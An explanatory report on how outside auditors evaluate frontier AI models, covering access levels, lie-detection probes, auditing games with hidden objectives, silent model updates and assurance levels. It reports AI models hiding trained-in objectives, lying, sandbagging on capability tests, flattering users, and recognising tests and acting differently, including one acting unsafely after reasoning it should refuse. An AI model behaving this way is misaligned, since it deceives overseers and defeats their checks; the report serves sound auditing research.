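Most outside researchers will never have the access that staff at Anthropic or OpenAI have, and how much they can learn with less depends on the question. An auditor can measure some kinds of bias by sending a model enough queries, but may need to examine the model's internals to catch a company that reports false answers. Even researchers with deep access can be misled if the model they are given to test differs from the one people use.

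### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

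Documents, staff and logs answer questions that no amount of access to the model can settle.

| Access | A question it can answer | Why the access above it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, before release | What could the model do if someone got past its safety filters? | The public product has its filters switched on |
| Grey-box | How likely is a dangerous reply that the model almost never gives? | Sampling may never produce the reply |
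| White-box | Does the model behave worse if the evaluator suppresses its internal signs of recognising a test? | The evaluator has to change the activations |
| Documents | What did the company reward during training? | The finished model doesn't contain a record of this |
| Staff | Do employees follow the written release procedure? | Documents describe the procedure, not what people do |
| Logs | How often did the system misbehave last month? | Employees see only a small part of its use |

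If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in a million attempts, an evaluator who samples 10,000 replies has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with grey-box access to the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely the reply is without sampling it, by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose an unofficial definition. They match black-box access and basic information to what the Code calls "best practice", which they treat as the minimum, and grey-box access and more detailed information to "the state of the art". In their view, white-box access with comprehensive information goes beyond the state of the art.

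Evaluators also need enough time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or computing power can make up for not seeing inside a model. Their simulated auditors were small neural networks, called probes, that learned to do an audit from labelled examples. The researchers varied the probe's size, how many queries it could use and how much of the target model it could see, and ran each combination 64 times.

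**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, which can be at most 1. It used 1,650 small classifiers that each sort cases into two categories. More queries reduced the error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

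This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. An auditor who simply compares approval rates after two queries per group has a standard error of:

√(0.24/2 + 0.24/2) ≈ 0.49

With 50 queries per group, it falls to about 0.10. More answers would help the auditor more than seeing how the model produced them.

**Manipulated answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might show the auditor an approval that the model had given to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

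Probes given only the final decision scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average. Access to the network layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the true input that later layers discard. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

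In the third task, the probe had to pick out lies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No view of the internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor who is refused internal access could therefore recover much of the loss, though on average not all of it, by negotiating for more data. For Mistral, one of the four models, more data could make up for the missing layers.

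These scores fell sharply when the probes were tested on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the probes did no better than chance on two of the models. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes learned to detect signs of being told to lie rather than signs of lying. A real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might deceive, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

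The experiments support the view that access needs depend on the task, but they do not establish exactly how much of one resource can replace another. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features. The probes were trained on examples with known answers, which an auditor of a new model may not have, and they did not allow for the follow-up questions a person would ask. Other methods might do better with the same resources. But the charts of resource trade-offs use the best of the 64 runs, chosen on the same data used for scoring, so they are somewhat optimistic.

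### Searching for a hidden objective

An "auditing game" tests whether teams of people can find a flaw that researchers have secretly trained into a model, without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, the model had learned to pursue high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the model's weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

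This was only one team studying one model. The team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that others can repeat. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version using various tools, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

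With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed only black-box access. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many fragments of plain text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where it could reveal things it would hide when answering as an assistant. White-box tools did less well, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowering it on models trained more strongly against confession. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

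The investigator may have made the white-box tools look less useful than they are, because it often failed to use what they revealed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger AI might have pursued that result. The best black-box tools require the evaluator to control the raw text that reaches the model, which consumer chatbots don't normally allow.

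Black-box access works well for measuring fairness, and in *AuditBench* it supported the best tools for finding hidden behaviours. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that such access is insufficient for rigorous audits, partly because no evaluator can sample more than a tiny share of possible inputs. That now looks too strong as a general rule, but the argument is more convincing for manipulated answers. It is also consistent with a second auditing game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their ability.

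### When the tested system is not the deployed one

A company can change a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study began in September 2025 with four models. A year later, the companies had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less than before.

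The replacement models had the same bias, but its size and form varied. An old audit can therefore still be a useful warning about a whole family of models after its measurements are no longer accurate for any of them. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, whereas AI companies promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, the company gave less notice than it had promised.

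Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked whether an outsider could use public information to verify that the model a company serves is the one in its safety report. None of the nine companies they examined published enough to do this. None of the seven that ran both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. One DeepSeek model name covered ten successive releases in 19 months.

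Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to the APIs and consumer chatbots of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2026. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and the seven systems often ranked in a different order through the API than through the chatbot (the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means the same order).

Some gaps were much larger. One test gives the model each side's account of a personal dispute and checks whether it agrees with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this 28.4 points more often as a chatbot than through the API, so an API test would have badly understated how readily it flatters users. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Some of the gap may come from different model versions, since the companies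 don't reveal exactly which model answers.

**Special versions.** Testing a model without its safeguards is useful because it shows what the model could do if they failed. But readers may mistake the result for a description of the product. Abraham and Bucknall note that some of Anthropic's scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. Results from testing before release can also differ from how the product behaves, because the company may keep changing the model while evaluators work on an earlier version.

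**Models that recognise tests.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. This measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted.

Internal signals suggest that some models recognize tests without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real Claude conversations that users had agreed to share. Evaluators who check only whether a model writes that it suspects a test will miss some of these cases.

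It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The difference may be because the episodes that raised suspicion contained more obvious dangers. In one of them, the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then poured a hazardous liquid anyway. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because a model appeared to recognise the test.

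Different records and checks would reveal each mismatch:

| Mismatch | Record or check |
|---|---|
| Silent update | A version number on every response, and the same test repeated regularly |
| API differs from chatbot | Identical prompts sent to both, and a record of the chatbot's model, instructions and filters |
| Special version | The exact version and safeguards behind each published score, and a hash of the model |
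| Recognised test | Comparison with real conversations, and white-box tests that suppress the signs of recognition |

A hash is a short code computed from a model's files, and it changes if the files change. The hosting company Replicate already identifies models this way, so the method is practical. But if the hash covers only the model, a company can still change the hidden instructions or filters without changing the hash.

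Outsiders can also detect some changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that word probabilities, which only some APIs provide, can reveal a single additional step of training. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for a host that secretly sends some requests to a different model. If the host diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute. Each may look normal on its own, so the test examines all 200 together, which costs less than $0.16 in API charges. The test must allow for legitimate differences in how hosts run the same model. It also needs a local copy of the advertised model, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

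These methods can detect a change, but an evaluator still has to find out whether it matters. A dated log from the company would make that much easier, as it would have in the 2020 Facebook experiments.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion, which readers can't judge from the amount of access the auditor had. At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's claims and examines more of the company.

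| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box testing and staff interviews | The areas examined are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
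| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access, with authority to examine anything | The monitoring equipment works as intended | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and software, with unannounced inspections | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when someone else ran them. Neither could rule out a secret model elsewhere in the company.

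Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The evaluators now inside OpenAI have some of the deep access that AAL-3 requires, but only within the agreed scope of their work.

Under this proposal, an audit would lose its validity when the model or its safeguards changed significantly, but nobody has settled how large that change should be. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a full new evaluation if a model's abilities or refusals shift past a threshold, updated documents if its answers to a fixed set of prompts drift, and a public log entry whenever the company changes a component such as a filter. A company could learn to keep its model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while other answers drifted, so evaluators would need to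 change the prompts or keep some secret.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Outside testers work under the company's terms of service, except where the law gives a regulator or researcher a right of access. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that could restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly banned it. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restricted using their services to build competing products, in language that might be broad enough to cover some testing. Wang and colleagues warn that terms restricting automated use of chatbots may deter others from repeating their study.

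Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. The company could not sue these researchers over the testing or suspend their accounts. It could promise this in its own terms without waiting for a law, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

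The proposal wouldn't give attackers immunity just for claiming to be researchers. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met the conditions. Abraham and Bucknall's version could also require researchers to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. Notice would be better after the test, since a company warned in advance could change the system first.

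There is also a risk that nobody would be liable if an approved system later caused harm. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the protection to be narrow enough not to excuse both the auditor and the developer.

### Security, privacy and cost

Deeper access creates security risks. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works with several companies might also disclose one company's secrets to another.

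An evaluator can use white-box methods without receiving a copy of the model. The company can run the requested analysis on its own servers and return the results, or let the evaluator work on site. It can also set accounts to expire automatically and divide sensitive material among several people. Contracts can require confidentiality and penalize leaks. These measures are common in other industries, and they make a blanket refusal of grey-box access hard to justify.

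Newer technical methods could protect both the evaluator and the company. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer in which an evaluator's test can run on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a specific claim about its system without revealing anything else, though they still need too much computing power for routine use on large models.

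Private conversations are harder to protect this way, because the sensitive part may be what the evaluator needs to read. An AI model could summarise them, but then the evaluator must trust the summary. Evaluators studying a model's abilities can often avoid the problem by writing their own prompts.

Evaluations also take up employees' time and can delay a release. A dedicated contact at the company and standard terms would make each one easier to negotiate. Giving auditors only the access their question requires would save more. For example, an auditor measuring a fairness gap can start with a large query allowance instead of access to the model's internals, which is expensive for the company to provide.
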